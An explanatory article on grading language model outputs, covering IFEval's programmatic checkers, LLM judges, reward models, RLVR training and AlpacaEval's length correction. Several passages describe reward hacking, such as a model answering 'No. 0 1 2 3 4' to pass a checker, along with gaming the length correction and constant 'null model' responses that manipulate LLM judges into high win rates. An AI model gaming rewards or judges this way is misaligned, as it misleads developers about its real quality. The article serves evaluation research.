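# Checkable Constraints and Usefulness in the Evaluation of Language Model Responses

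## Two ways to grade a response

A large language model is a program that produces text in reply to a written prompt. People use these models to draft letters, summarise documents, explain school subjects and write code. The laboratories that build them need to know whether one model does these tasks better than another, or whether the latest round of training helped. This is easy to judge for arithmetic problems, which have one right answer, but most prompts don't. Thousands of different explanations of photosynthesis would be good, for example, and thousands more would be bad in different ways.

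Evaluators grade responses to open-ended prompts in two main ways. One is to test only the parts of the prompt that a short program can check, such as a word limit or a required keyword. *Instruction-Following Evaluation for Large Language Models* (Zhou, Lu and colleagues, 2023) introduced IFEval, the standard benchmark (a fixed set of test prompts with a scoring rule) of this kind. The other is to ask a person or another language model how good the response is. AlpacaEval, for example, has a model pick the better of two responses. A program costs almost nothing to run and returns the same verdict every time, but it can give full marks to a response nobody would want. A human or model judge can assess whether a response is useful, but can be biased or inconsistent.

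### Request, constraints and response

Yoon, Seo and colleagues (2026), in *Diagnosing and Correcting Reward Hacking in Verifiable Instruction Following*, split a prompt into a request *x* (the task itself) and constraints *c* (the conditions on the response). For example, a prompt might ask for an explanation of photosynthesis in exactly three bullet points, using the word "light" twice. The request is to explain photosynthesis, and the constraints are the number of bullets and the two uses of "light". IFEval has templates for both kinds of constraint.

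For each constraint, a programmer can write a checker (also called a verifier in papers) that takes the response *y* and returns pass or fail. The result is *V(c, y)*, which is 1 for a pass and 0 for a fail. With several constraints, *V* is 1 only if all of them hold. The checker does not take *x* as an input, so the one for this prompt would return the same number if the request had been about the French Revolution. Utility, *U(x, c, y)*, is how far the response serves the purpose of the person who asked, and it depends on all three inputs. Nobody observes *U* directly, so judges can only estimate it.

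Here is a good answer that complies:

- Plants absorb light with chlorophyll, the green pigment in their leaves.
- The energy of that light splits water, which releases oxygen and charges small carrier molecules.
- Those carriers power the building of sugar out of carbon dioxide.

And here is an empty answer that complies just as well:

- light
- light
- photosynthesis

A third answer repeats the good one word for word and adds a fourth bullet about how the plant burns some of the sugar and stores the rest as starch. The utilities in the table are invented and use a scale of 1 to 10.

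| Answer | Three bullets | "light" twice | *V* | *U* |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Good, compliant | pass | pass | 1 | 9 |
| Empty, compliant | pass | pass | 1 | 1 |
| Good, four bullets | fail | pass | 0 | 8 |

The empty answer earns its full marks because it has three bullets and contains the required word twice. *V* is correct about the constraints and is misleading only to a reader who takes it for *U*. Checkers do have bugs, though, and *Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable yet Noisy Rewards under Imperfect Verifiers* (Cai, Wang and colleagues, 2025) uses the standard names for the resulting errors, which are false positives, where the checker accepts a wrong answer, and false negatives, where it rejects a right one. Zhou and colleagues describe an email that must end with a set postscript. If the model puts the postscript in bold, the formatting marks prevent a plain text match and a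 compliant email fails the check. Their looser check strips such marks and also tries the response without its first or last line, but it can then accept a response that broke a word limit. A careless checker for the photosynthesis prompt might likewise count "sunlight" as "light". These are all mistakes about *c*, and better code can reduce them.

The 8 for the four-bullet answer also needs some defence, because constraints are part of utility. Pyatkin, Malik and colleagues (2025) write in *Generalizing Verifiable Instruction Following* that users add them "to craft a more useful answer". If the user is making a slide, a fourth bullet takes a few seconds to edit out, and 8 is fair. If the user's software pastes the bullets into a form with three fields, the fourth bullet may break the form, and the right number is nearer 2. Checkers therefore measure something that matters, and the conflict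 arises when compliance is treated as a measure of the whole response.

### What a constraint costs

Some constraints make an answer worse no matter who writes it. Pyatkin and colleagues mention a tiramisu recipe in which no word may occur twice, and a one-sentence summary in which each word must start with the next letter of the alphabet. Even a good cook with a large vocabulary would write a poor recipe without repeating a word. A drop in quality under an added constraint is therefore not, by itself, evidence that the model did badly.

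The following bookkeeping keeps the two sources of loss apart. It is this text's own device and not a result from the literature. Let *Q* be how well an answer serves the request alone, leaving the constraints aside. Then

$$Q_{\text{best}} - Q_{\text{given}} = \underbrace{(Q_{\text{best}} - Q_{\text{best compliant}})}_{\text{unavoidable cost}} + \underbrace{(Q_{\text{best compliant}} - Q_{\text{given}})}_{\text{avoidable loss}}$$

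The unavoidable loss is never negative, since the compliant answers are a subset of all answers. The avoidable loss is never negative either, provided the given answer complies. (An answer that breaks the rule can score higher on *Q* than the best compliant one, as the four-bullet answer might.) Suppose the best unconstrained explanation of photosynthesis scores 10 and the best one in three bullets scores 9. The empty answer scores 1, nine points below the best unconstrained explanation. One of those points was lost to the constraint, and the other eight were avoidable.

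Nobody can compute the best possible answer, so evaluators compare a model's answer under the constraint with the same model's answer without it. Yoon and colleagues did this with DeepSeek V4 Pro, a 2026 model from the Chinese company DeepSeek. Given a request alone, it wrote an explanation that their judges scored at 9.33 out of 10. When they also required the response to include exactly five numbers, it replied "No. 0 1 2 3 4", which passes the checker but scored 2.00. Any better compliant answer gives a lower bound on how much of that 7.33-point drop was avoidable. If someone can write one that scores 8, at least six points were. An explanation with exactly five numbers doesn't sound hard to write, so most of the loss here looks avoidable, whereas most of the loss for the tiramisu recipe probably isn't.

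### Properties of a good grader

A grader should be valid, meaning that its scores rise and fall with how useful the response is to the user. Its scores should also be reproducible, so that another laboratory can get the same results a year later. Each score has to take few resources to produce, because one pass through the training data that Yoon and colleagues used, with eight responses to each of 95,373 prompts, requires about 760,000 scores. The grader should also resist gaming, so that a model or its developer cannot easily raise the score without improving the answers.

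Zhou and colleagues argued for checkers mainly because they are cheaper and give reproducible results. Human raters are slow and expensive, and they disagree with one another. A model's ratings are only as good as its judgment. Zhou and colleagues also pointed out that it is unclear what standard a rater should apply to an instruction like "write with a funny tone."

It is less clear which method is harder to game. *DeepSeek-R1* (2025), DeepSeek's report on training a model to reason, explains that its developers rewarded mathematics and coding with fixed rules. They avoided learned graders for reasoning tasks because they had seen models exploit them in large training runs. This choice makes sense when the rule compares a final answer with a known solution, since it is hard to pass such a test without solving the problem. The argument is much weaker for a program that counts bullet points.

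### Judges, reward models and rubrics

An LLM judge is a language model prompted to score a response or to choose the better of two. The prompt that Yoon and colleagues used asks for a whole number from 1 to 10 and lists helpfulness, relevance, accuracy, depth and creativity as criteria. The judge's verdict is an estimate of response quality, and its reliability varies with the material. *IF-RewardBench* (2026), a benchmark for judges of instruction following, found that judges generally did better on numerical and format constraints, where the standard is explicit. They did worse as the number of constraints and conversation turns grew. They also did worse on responses from stronger models, probably because those responses are better and more alike, which makes it harder to use judges to rank the strongest models.

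A reward model differs from a judge in that its developers train it for the job. They collect pairs of responses in which a person or a model has marked the preferred one, and train the reward model to give the preferred response the higher score. In the usual form, the Bradley–Terry model, the difference between two scores fixes the probability that a rater prefers response *a* to response *b*:

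$$P(a \succ b) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(r_a - r_b)}}$$

Reward models are the usual grader in reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), which Lambert (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, credits with the success of ChatGPT. If one response scores 2 points higher than another, that corresponds to about an 88% chance of being preferred. Lambert stresses that such a score is at best a proxy for what users want.

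A rubric is a list of criteria written for one prompt, each of which a judge marks as met or not met. *Soft-SVeRL* (2026), a paper on training with rubrics, justifies splitting up the verdict on the grounds that a single yes or no cannot distinguish a response that meets most of a complex prompt's requirements from one that meets none. If the marks are averaged, a response that meets two of three criteria scores 2/3. For the photosynthesis prompt, a rubric might contain the two constraints plus two content criteria, that the answer names water and carbon dioxide as inputs and that it mentions oxygen. The good answer then scores 1, the four-bullet answer 0.75 and the empty answer 0.5. The order is now right, though 0.5 is generous for "light, light, photosynthesis". The scores also depend on who chooses the criteria, which in *Soft-SVeRL* is a language model.

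### Training on the verdict

A grader can be used to train a model as well as to rank finished ones. In reinforcement learning, the model under training (the policy) writes responses, a grader gives each a number called the reward, and the training algorithm makes highly rewarded responses more probable. *Tulu 3* (2024), a report on an openly released family of models, introduced the name reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR) for the variant in which a program grades responses instead of a reward model. A response gets a fixed reward if it passes the program's check and nothing if it fails, and a penalty discourages the policy from drifting too far from the base policy, the model before the run. Half of the 29,946 training prompts were mathematics problems with known answers, and the other half had verifiable constraints of the IFEval type. Pyatkin and colleagues call RLVR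 with constraint checkers IF-RLVR.

They trained with GRPO (group relative policy optimization), an algorithm from *DeepSeekMath* (2024). The policy generates a group of answers to the same prompt, and the grader scores each one. GRPO subtracts the group's average from each score and divides by the group's standard deviation. The result measures how much better or worse each answer did than the others in the group. The algorithm then makes the better answers more probable and the worse ones less probable. An older algorithm, PPO, trains a second network, typically about as large as the policy, to predict the score. GRPO uses the group average instead, so it doesn't need the second network.

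Suppose a group contains the three photosynthesis answers and a plain paragraph without bullets, and the reward is *V*. The good answer and the empty answer score 1, while the four-bullet answer and the paragraph score 0. The mean and standard deviation are both 0.5, so the adjusted scores are +1 for the first two and −1 for the others. Training pushes the policy toward the empty answer as strongly as toward the good one, and away from a readable explanation.

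### Reward hacking and Goodhart's law

Reward hacking means raising the measured reward by behaviour that does not serve the goal the reward stands for. It is an instance of Goodhart's law. Goodhart originally observed that a statistical regularity tends to collapse once someone uses it for control. Lambert quotes the popular version, "When a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure". *IFDECORATOR* (2025) applies this to instruction following, where verification scores correlate with task completion until strong optimisation breaks the correlation. Lambert distinguishes reward hacking from overfitting, in which a model does well on its training examples but badly on new examples of the same task. A reward-hacking model may score well on new examples too, but the score does not fully capture the goal.

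Moya, Thornley and Lin (2026), in *Verifier Errors in RLVR*, work out when this happens in a simplified setting, where every response is either correct or not and the verifier accepts all correct ones. Let *p* be the share of responses that the verifier accepts, and *q* the share of accepted responses that are in fact wrong. The reward is *p*, and the share of correct responses is *p*(1 − *q*). If training raises *p* from 50% to 80% while *q* climbs from 10% to 50%, the reward curve looks splendid and correct responses have fallen from 45% to 40%. In general correctness falls whenever

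$$p\,\frac{dq}{dt} > (1-q)\,\frac{dp}{dt},$$

that is, when the shift toward wrong answers among the accepted ones outweighs the gain from accepting more. Moya and colleagues also show that wrong answers pull on the training update in proportion to their share of accepted answers, so a growing share can feed its own growth. Utility comes in degrees and correctness in their model does not, so the result carries over to bullet points and keywords only by analogy, but I see no reason to expect graded utility to make the problem go away.

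The same paper proves a limit on what anyone can learn from the training record alone. Two worlds can have the same prompts, responses and verdicts even if every accepted answer is correct in one and some are incorrect in the other. The training record is identical in both, so no monitor that uses only that record can tell them apart, however long it runs. Distinguishing them requires audits, meaning labels of true correctness for at least some of the accepted answers. A person who reads "light, light, photosynthesis" and sees that it explains nothing has carried out such an audit, using information about the request that was not available to the checker.

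## IFEval and grading by program

IFEval grades responses with short programs. Zhou and colleagues, most of them at Google, released it in November 2023. To avoid the drawbacks of human and model raters, they included only constraints that a simple program can check, such as "write 450 to 500 words".

### How the prompts were made

The benchmark has 25 types of constraint in nine groups.

| Group | Types | Example |
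|---|---|---|
| Keywords | 4 | Use a given word *N* times |
| Language | 1 | Write the entire response in a given language |
| Length | 4 | Answer with at most *N* sentences |
| Detectable content | 2 | Add a postscript |
| Detectable format | 6 | Wrap the entire output in JSON |
| Combination | 2 | Repeat the request word for word, then answer |
| Change of case | 3 | Use no capital letters |
| Start and end | 2 | Finish with a given phrase |
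| Punctuation | 1 | Use no commas |

Zhou and colleagues chose these types because they thought them "either easy to verify or common in real-world applications". A constraint could therefore qualify just by being easy to check, even if few people would ask for it.

Zhou and colleagues created the prompts in four steps. They first generated requests like "write an essay" with one to three random constraints at the end. Some random combinations are impossible, such as five paragraphs in under 20 words, so they used a language model to find and remove illogical prompts. They then had a model rephrase the rest, because a model might learn uniform phrasing instead of the constraint. Finally, they checked and edited every prompt by hand, which left 541 prompts. *How Persona Conditioning Changes Open-Ended Task Execution* (2026), which reuses the design, reports that 56.4% of the prompts have one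 constraint, 33.1% have two and 10.5% have three. That comes to about 834 constraints.

According to *IndicIFEval* (2026), a version of the benchmark for 14 Indic languages, each test case has four fields: an identifying number, the prompt, the names of the constraints, and their parameters (such as the required word or the number of sentences). The model receives only the prompt. The checkers use the constraint names and parameters, so a mistake in those fields can make a checker enforce a rule that is not in the prompt.

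### Four scores for one response

IFEval reports accuracy at two levels. Instruction-level accuracy is the share of all constraints that the responses satisfy. Prompt-level accuracy is the share of prompts for which the response satisfies every constraint, so a response that violates one of three constraints counts as a failure.

Each level has a strict and a loose version. The strict version runs the checker on the response as written. The loose version also runs it on seven edited copies, which cover every combination of removing the bold and italic marks, the first line (often something like "Sure, here it is:") and the last line. It counts a constraint as satisfied if the original or any copy passes.

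Inspect Evals' *IFEval*, an implementation in a library hosted by the UK's AI Security Institute, gives an example prompt from the dataset that asks for a summary of the Wikipedia page on Raymond III, Count of Tripoli, in 300 or more words, with no commas and at least three highlighted sections. Suppose a model opens with the line "Sure, here is the summary you asked for:" and continues with 295 words that include three highlighted sections and no commas. With the eight-word opening line, the response has 303 words.

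| Constraint | As written | First line removed | Strict | Loose |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No commas | fail | pass | fail | pass |
| Three highlighted sections | pass | pass | pass | pass |
| 300 or more words | pass (303) | fail (295) | pass | pass |

The response scores 2/3 at the instruction level and 0 at the prompt level under the strict criterion, and 1 at both levels under the loose criterion. Inspect Evals also averages the four scores, which gives 0.67 here.

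The loose score of 1 is generous. Each of the eight versions of the response has either a comma or too few words, so none meets all three constraints. The response passes because the loose criterion tests each constraint separately and can use a different version for each. Zhou and colleagues meant the loose score to complement the strict one.

They tested two models, GPT-4 from OpenAI and PaLM 2 S, a small model from Google, with responses collected in November and August 2023.

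| Score | GPT-4 | PaLM 2 S |
|---|---|---|
| Prompt level, strict | 76.89% | 43.07% |
| Prompt level, loose | 79.30% | 46.95% |
| Instruction level, strict | 83.57% | 55.76% |
| Instruction level, loose | 85.37% | 59.11% |

The gap between the two levels is almost exactly what it would be if each constraint were passed or failed independently. If GPT-4 had an 83.57% chance of satisfying any constraint, regardless of what else was in the prompt, it would pass 83.6% of prompts with one constraint, 69.8% of those with two and 58.4% of those with three. Weighted by the number of prompts, these average 76.4%, and the actual figure was 76.89%. The same calculation for PaLM 2 S gives 43.6%, and the actual figure was 43.07%. Prompts with several constraints therefore seem to have been harder mainly because there were more chances to fail.

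An "IFEval score" without a named metric is ambiguous. GPT-4's result could be reported as 77%, 85% or, with the Inspect Evals average, 81%. Scores from different papers should be compared only when both report the same metric.

### Nonsense that passes and good answers that fail

A response that repeats the word "Tripoli" 300 times, with three instances highlighted, would get full marks on the Raymond III prompt. A fluent biography with invented battles and wrong dates would too, which is more worrying because a reader could easily miss the errors.

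The checkers can leave explicit requests in the prompt untested. One example prompt in Zhou and colleagues' paper asks who built the first artificial ice rink and requests the name, location and year in less than 487 words. The model replied with John Gamgee, London and 1876. The only verifiable constraint is the word limit, so a reply with the wrong person and no year would still pass. The limit is also hundreds of words above what the answer needs, so a pass reveals very little about the model.

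The opposite error happens when a checker rejects a response that followed the prompt. *Revisiting the Reliability of Language Models in Instruction-Following* (Dong, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) documents several cases. One prompt requires the letter "o" at least six times, but the stored parameter is set to fewer than six, so almost any English paragraph satisfies the prompt and fails the check. Another prompt requires the character "#" at least four times, but the original checker could only count the letters a to z. Dong and colleagues also found prompts whose constraints no response could satisfy together. They report that only a small number of cases were flawed, and they corrected these before running their own tests.

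Programs that grade mathematics and science answers have a better-documented error rate. *Checking the Checkers* (2026), a review of such programs, reports that when a rule-based checker accepts a mathematical answer, the answer is correct at least 99% of the time. But these checkers accept only 86% to 93% of correct answers on average, and as few as 35% to 58% on general science questions. In one audit of 226,000 rejected responses, 38.5% were correct, mostly with differences in language, formatting or notation. These rates don't apply to IFEval, because recognising that two formulas are equivalent is much harder than finding a comma. But IFEval's strict check makes the same sort of mistake when it rejects the bold postscript, because it also compares surface forms.

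### Saturation

Two years after its release, IFEval could no longer separate the best models. Dong and colleagues tested 46 models on the corrected prompts with the strict prompt-level score, the hardest of the four. OpenAI's GPT-5 reached 95.9%. Qwen3-4B, an open model from Alibaba that has about four billion parameters and can run on a laptop, reached 85.2%. GPT-4 had scored 76.89% in 2023 on the uncorrected prompts.

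A score of 95.9% means that GPT-5 failed about 22 of the 541 prompts. The runner-up scored 95.6%, a difference of about two prompts. The 95% margin of error is about plus or minus 1.7 points, so the ranking at the top is mostly noise. No later model can improve on GPT-5 by more than 4.1 points. Some of the rise in scores since 2023 reflects overfitting to the 25 constraint types, as Pyatkin and colleagues found when they tested models on new ones.

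Researchers still used IFEval in 2026, but alongside other benchmarks. *SEIF* (2026), a paper on training models to follow instructions, calls IFEval foundational and reports it as one of six benchmarks. IFEval now works best as a minimum standard that reveals a problem when a model scores low, since a high score no longer distinguishes a model from its competitors.

### Whether the method shaped the benchmark

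Mehta, Panavas and colleagues (2026), in *ComplexConstraints and Beyond*, make the more basic criticism that IFEval sacrificed validity for checkability, since "incoherent nonsense" can pass if it avoids commas and the letter "c". They think the ability IFEval is supposed to measure should have determined its contents, but the evaluation method did instead. Scale AI's *Instruction Following*, the web page for a rival benchmark, also objects that automatic grading limits the scenarios IFEval can include, and adds that public benchmarks are prone to overfitting.

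Both critics have a commercial interest in their argument. Mehta and colleagues work at Surge AI, which, like Scale AI, sells data and evaluations produced by human experts. Both critics recommend that kind of work as the remedy, which for Mehta and colleagues means rubrics written by experts. But part of their case rests on the paper by Zhou and colleagues, who chose constraints because they were easy to verify and listed making the prompts "more related to real-world applications" as future work.

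The best evidence on what people ask for comes from *WildIFEval*, by Lior, Yehudai and colleagues (2025). They started from a public collection of a million conversations, many from Chatbot Arena, a website where people try out language models. They took the first message of each conversation and removed code, toxic content and languages other than English. A language model then picked out the messages that most clearly contained constraints, and another listed the constraints in each. This produced 7,523 tasks with 24,731 distinct constraints, an average of 3.25 per task, about twice the average in IFEval.

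Lior and colleagues sorted the constraints into eight types: what to include or avoid, what to emphasise, editing, quality, length, format, persona, and style. These types give a rough idea of which constraints a program can check, although they were not chosen for that purpose. Programs can check most length limits and many formats, but the most common types were what to include or avoid and what to emphasise. A program can search for a required word, but it can't easily tell whether an essay gives enough weight to the causes of a war.

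In one worked example, a user asks for a 150-word paragraph on epidermolysis bullosa, a genetic skin disease. It must cover the disease's clinical features, most common genetic causes and inheritance pattern, in English that a reader without medical training can follow. Of these five constraints, a program could reliably check only the word count, though a readability formula might give a crude estimate of how plain the English is. The user probably wouldn't mind if the paragraph ran to 170 words, but a wrong inheritance pattern could do real harm.

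So the critics are right that IFEval covers a small and unrepresentative part of what users ask for. The sample is biased too, since Lior and colleagues kept only the messages that a model was most certain contained constraints, and they removed coding tasks, where exact formats matter a great deal. But these biases would have to be much larger for commas and capital letters to be typical concerns among users.

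A narrow test can still rank models correctly. Lior and colleagues compared how their benchmark and IFEval ranked models and found a Kendall's tau above 0.82, which means the two ordered roughly nine out of ten pairs of models the same way. This supports IFEval less than it seems to, because their benchmark agreed about as closely with MMLU and GPQA, which are multiple-choice tests of knowledge. The 14 models also ranged from 0.5 billion to 671 billion parameters, and almost any reasonable test would put the largest above the smallest. The correlation is also weak evidence about models that developers have trained specifically to pass the checks.

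### What exact checks are good for

In Lior and colleagues' study, models did worst on length constraints, especially when the user wanted an exact number of words. But the grader was a language model, DeepSeek-V3, which had to judge length by reading the text, so some of the recorded failures may have been grading errors. A program would have counted the words correctly every time. Lior and colleagues suggest that future evaluations choose the grading method by constraint type. *ComplexIF* (2026) does this, using programs for format constraints and an LLM judge for instructions about meaning.

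Judges also make mistakes that a sensible program would not. When Mehta and colleagues asked their judge whether a poem avoided alliteration, it counted the phrase "his heart" as alliteration. They fixed this by rewriting the criterion to define alliteration as repeated stressed consonants at the start of words, which is closer to a rule that a program could apply.

Human grading has different limits. Scale AI had more than 40 people write 1,054 private prompts, compared each pair of models at least 50 times, and had three people do every comparison. At that rate, the 19 models on its leaderboard would require more than 25,000 human comparisons. Outsiders can't repeat the test because the prompts are private. The scores still clustered between 79% and 92%, and Scale AI retired the benchmark in January 2025.

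Grading by program allows experiments that would be too expensive with human graders. Dong and colleagues wrote nine variants of each IFEval prompt, some reworded, some with an extra harmless constraint and some with a changed parameter or task. They counted how often a model passed all ten versions, which takes almost 250,000 verdicts for 46 models. GPT-5's score fell from 95.9% on the original prompts to 78.4% on this stricter measure, and the score of the weakest model, Qwen3-0.6B, fell from 58.0% to 22.2%.

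These drops occur partly because passing ten tests is harder than passing one. A model with a 95.9% chance of passing each of ten independent tests would pass all ten only 66% of the time, so GPT-5 was more consistent than that. Dong and colleagues also gave some models the original prompt ten times, with random variation in the responses. Llama-3.3-70B, an open model from Meta, passed all ten attempts for 85.6% of prompts, compared with 71.0% for the ten different versions. This difference of about 15 points is a better estimate of the effect of changing the prompt than the drop from the model's single-prompt score of 92.1%.

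### Reasoning and constraint accuracy

Step-by-step reasoning usually helps models with mathematics and planning, but it can make them worse at following the instructions in IFEval. Li, Yu and colleagues (2025), in *When Thinking Fails*, gave models the IFEval prompts twice, once as written and once with an instruction to think step by step before answering. The checkers graded only the final answer, using the loose instruction-level score. Scores fell for 12 of the 13 models in the main table, and the average across all 13 dropped by 5.6 points.

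| Model | Direct answer | After reasoning |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-3-8B | 75.2% | 59.0% |
| Llama-3.1-70B | 85.6% | 77.3% |
| Claude 3.5 Haiku | 86.9% | 79.5% |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 85.2% | 84.3% |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 90.6% | 90.2% |
| Mixtral-8x7B | 53.0% | 56.4% |

Li and colleagues then read the cases by hand. Reasoning helped with demands that need planning, such as valid JSON or six uses of the letter "q". It hurt when the model focused on the content and missed a simple rule, such as a word limit. It also led models to add material that seemed helpful but broke a constraint, such as an English translation in a response that was supposed to be entirely in another language.

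They also measured attention, a quantity inside the network that determines how strongly each earlier word influences the next one. When the models wrote their answers after reasoning, less attention went to the words that stated the constraints. Li and colleagues offer this only as a partial explanation. It fits with one of their remedies, in which the model reviews its draft answer before finalising it. Qwen2.5-7B scored 63.6% when answering directly, 57.7% after ordinary reasoning and 74.3% after a review, so what the model reasons about seems to matter.

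The result may not apply to newer models. Most of the large drops came from models that were told to reason but had not been trained to. When Li and colleagues compared models trained for reasoning with their ordinary counterparts, the scores differed by only 0.4 points for Claude 3.7 Sonnet and 1.9 points between DeepSeek-V3 and DeepSeek-R1. Dong and colleagues later found that more reasoning usually made models more consistent across variants of a prompt, especially GPT-5-mini, although it made Qwen3-32B less consistent. *Inverse IFEval* (2025), which tests models on instructions that go against their training habits, found a large advantage for reasoning. With a language model as the judge, the thinking version of Qwen3-235B scored 54.2% on the English prompts and the ordinary version scored 40.3%.

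If reasoning made the models focus more on content and less on word limits, their explanations and summaries may have improved while their IFEval scores fell. Some users would prefer that result. IFEval scores can't show whether the writing improved, so a person or a model would have to compare the answers written with and without reasoning and judge which is better.

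## AlpacaEval and grading by a language model's preference

AlpacaEval makes such comparisons automatically. For each prompt, an LLM judge chooses between a response from the tested model and one from a fixed reference model. The win rate is the share of prompts on which the judge picks the tested model. Because the judge's input includes the prompt, an answer like "light, light, photosynthesis" should lose to almost any real explanation. The win rate is only a relative measure, so a model that beats a weak reference 60% of the time may still write poor answers.

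### Agreement with human raters

*Judging LLM-as-a-Judge with MT-Bench and Chatbot Arena* (Zheng, Chiang and colleagues, 2023) provided much of the early evidence that a language model can judge responses. It introduced MT-Bench, a set of 80 two-part questions in eight categories such as writing and coding. For one question, the model has to write a travel blog post about Hawaii, then rewrite it so that every sentence starts with the letter A. Six models answered the questions. GPT-4 and 58 people, most of them graduate students, then compared the answers in pairs.

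With ties excluded, GPT-4 agreed with a human rater 85% of the time, while two human raters agreed with each other 81% of the time. Random choices would agree half the time. With ties included, the figures were 66% and 63%, compared with a third for random choices.

People agreed with GPT-4 more than with one another, which can happen if GPT-4 usually sides with the majority, since either of two individual raters may depart from the majority view. If raters judge independently and agree with one another 81% of the time, a judge that always sided with the majority would match a random rater at most about 89% of the time, and GPT-4 was already close to that limit.

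But agreement ranged from about 70% when the two models were similar in strength to nearly 100% when they were very unequal. GPT-4 was therefore least reliable in the comparisons that developers often care about most, such as between a model and its slightly improved successor.

### Biases of the early judges

Zheng and colleagues also looked for biases. To measure position bias, they had GPT-3.5 answer each question twice and showed each judge model the two answers in both orders. GPT-4 gave consistent verdicts in 65% of cases, favoured whichever answer came first in 30%, and favoured the second in 5%. Claude-v1, an early Anthropic model, was consistent in only 24% and favoured the first answer in 75%. People might not have been able to tell these answers apart either, so the bias should matter less in ordinary comparisons. A simple remedy is to run the judge twice with the order swapped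 and count a win only if the same answer wins both times.

"Judging LLM-as-a-Judge with MT-Bench and Chatbot Arena" tested for verbosity bias by taking 23 answers that contained a numbered list and adding a reworded copy of the list, which made each answer longer without adding information. Claude-v1 and GPT-3.5 each preferred the padded version in 21 cases, and GPT-4 preferred it in two.

The evidence that judge models favour their own answers was weaker. GPT-4 gave its own answers a win rate about 10% higher than human raters did, and Claude-v1 gave its own a win rate about 25% higher. But both judges also favoured some other models, and GPT-3.5 did not favour itself. The researchers concluded that they had too little data to say whether the bias existed.

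GPT-4 also accepted wrong answers to math questions that it could solve by itself. With the ordinary prompt, it made this mistake in 14 of 20 trials. When the researchers had it solve the problem separately and then showed it that solution as a reference, it made the mistake in three.

### How longer answers raised the win rate

AlpacaEval has 805 prompts, chosen to resemble what people typed into a public demo of Alpaca, an early instruction-following model from Stanford. In AlpacaEval 2, GPT-4 Turbo is both the reference model and the judge. The judge returns a probability instead of a bare choice. If *f* is the probability that it prefers the tested model's response $z_m$ to the reference response $z_b$ on prompt *x*, then

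$$\text{win rate} = 100 \times \text{average over } x \text{ of } f(z_m, z_b, x).$$

A program randomises the order of the two responses, which cancels position bias on average. The designers did not correct for length at first, because human raters in their data also liked longer answers. Once AlpacaEval became a public leaderboard, developers had a reason to make their models' answers far longer than human raters would have liked.

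Dubois, Galambosi and colleagues (2024), in *Length-Controlled AlpacaEval*, measured how easy this was. They ran each model with its standard prompt, with a request to be concise, and with a request for as much detail as possible. The table gives the win rates before and after the paper's correction for length.

| Model | Original: concise | Standard | Detailed | Corrected: concise | Standard | Detailed |
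|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 Turbo | 22.9% | 50.0% | 64.3% | 41.9% | 50.0% | 51.6% |
| Mixtral-8x7B | 13.7% | 18.3% | 24.6% | 23.0% | 23.7% | 23.2% |
| Claude 2.1 | 9.2% | 15.7% | 24.4% | 18.2% | 25.3% | 30.3% |

Adding one sentence to the prompt raised GPT-4 Turbo's win rate against its own standard responses from 50% to 64.3%. It also moved Claude 2.1 from below the standard version of Mixtral to well above it. Some of these gains may be real, since a more detailed answer can be more useful. But a benchmark meant to compare models should not depend this much on one sentence about style.

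### The length correction

Dubois and colleagues left the judge alone and corrected its verdicts afterwards. They fitted a logistic regression that predicts the judge's preference from three terms:

$$q = \text{logistic}\Big(\underbrace{\theta_m - \theta_b}_{\text{model}} + \underbrace{\phi \tanh\frac{\text{len}(z_m) - \text{len}(z_b)}{s}}_{\text{length}} + \underbrace{(\psi_m - \psi_b)\,\gamma_x}_{\text{instruction}}\Big)$$

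The logistic function turns any number into a probability, with 0 becoming 50%, as in the Bradley–Terry model. The model term is the tested model's general advantage over the reference. The instruction term adjusts for the prompt, since the reference model might be especially good at coding. In the length term, *s* is the standard deviation of the length differences across prompts, and $\phi$ is how strongly length affects the verdict. The tanh function flattens out for large differences, so making an already long answer even longer has little further effect.

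The corrected win rate uses the same formula with the length term set to zero. It estimates what the judge would have preferred if the two responses had been equally long, without rewriting any responses or running the judge again.

In an invented example with three prompts, the tested model is somewhat weaker than the reference, with a model term of −0.5, and $\phi$ is 1.2. If *s* is 800 characters, a response 800 characters longer than the reference's has a length term of 1.2 × tanh(1) = 0.91.

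| Prompt | Extra characters | Length term | Instruction term | Original probability | Length term set to zero |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Explain photosynthesis | 800 | 0.91 | 0.2 | 64.9% | 42.6% |
| Give a tiramisu recipe | 1,200 | 1.09 | 0 | 64.2% | 37.8% |
| Fix a Python function | 0 | 0 | −0.4 | 28.9% | 28.9% |
| Average | | | | 52.7% | 36.4% |

The model looks slightly better than the reference under the original win rate and clearly worse under the corrected one. The correction removes the estimated advantage of length rather than penalising long answers as such, which helps models that write short answers. The June 2023 version of GPT-4, whose answers were about 44% shorter than GPT-4 Turbo's, rose from 15.8% to 30.2% and climbed 20 places on the leaderboard. Open models trained with RLHF lost the most, which fits the suspicion that their developers had benefited from the length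 bias.

The correction's main weakness is its assumption that the effect of length can be separated from the effect of quality. The regression estimates $\phi$ from whether a model does better on the prompts where its answers are relatively long. If those answers are longer because they contain more good content, the regression will attribute some of the benefit of that content to length, and the correction will remove it.

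Dubois and colleagues tested the result against Chatbot Arena, where people vote between anonymous models. Across 38 models, the Spearman correlation between the two rankings rose from 0.94 to 0.98 (1 would mean identical rankings). The improvement had a p-value of 0.07, so it is plausible but not firmly established. Chatbot Arena is also an imperfect standard, because its voters may like long answers too.

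The correction also created a new way to cheat. Someone could cut a model's bad answers down to a few characters and leave its good answers intact. The regression would then attribute the losses to length and add most of them back. With GPT-4's answers, this trick gave a win rate of 3.7% before the correction and 25.9% after it. Dubois and colleagues added a penalty on large values of $\phi$, which reduced the corrected rate to 12.2%, still more than three times the uncorrected one.

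Even so, AlpacaEval can detect losses that checkers cannot. Pyatkin and colleagues, for example, found that AlpacaEval scores fell after they trained models on constraint checkers.

### A constant response with a high win rate

Zheng, Pang and colleagues (2024) showed in *Cheating Automatic LLM Benchmarks* that a model can get a higher score than real models without answering the prompts. They built "null models", which return the same text whatever the prompt. The best one reached a length-controlled win rate of 86.5% on AlpacaEval 2, when the best verified result from a real model was 57.5%. It also scored 9.55 out of 10 on MT-Bench, above the best verified score of 8.96.

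Constant responses that praised themselves or asked for a high rating won less than 1% of comparisons. The successful text interfered with how the judge read the comparison. A response can disrupt an LLM judge in this way, but not a program that counts bullet points, because the LLM judge receives its grading instructions and the responses together as one text.

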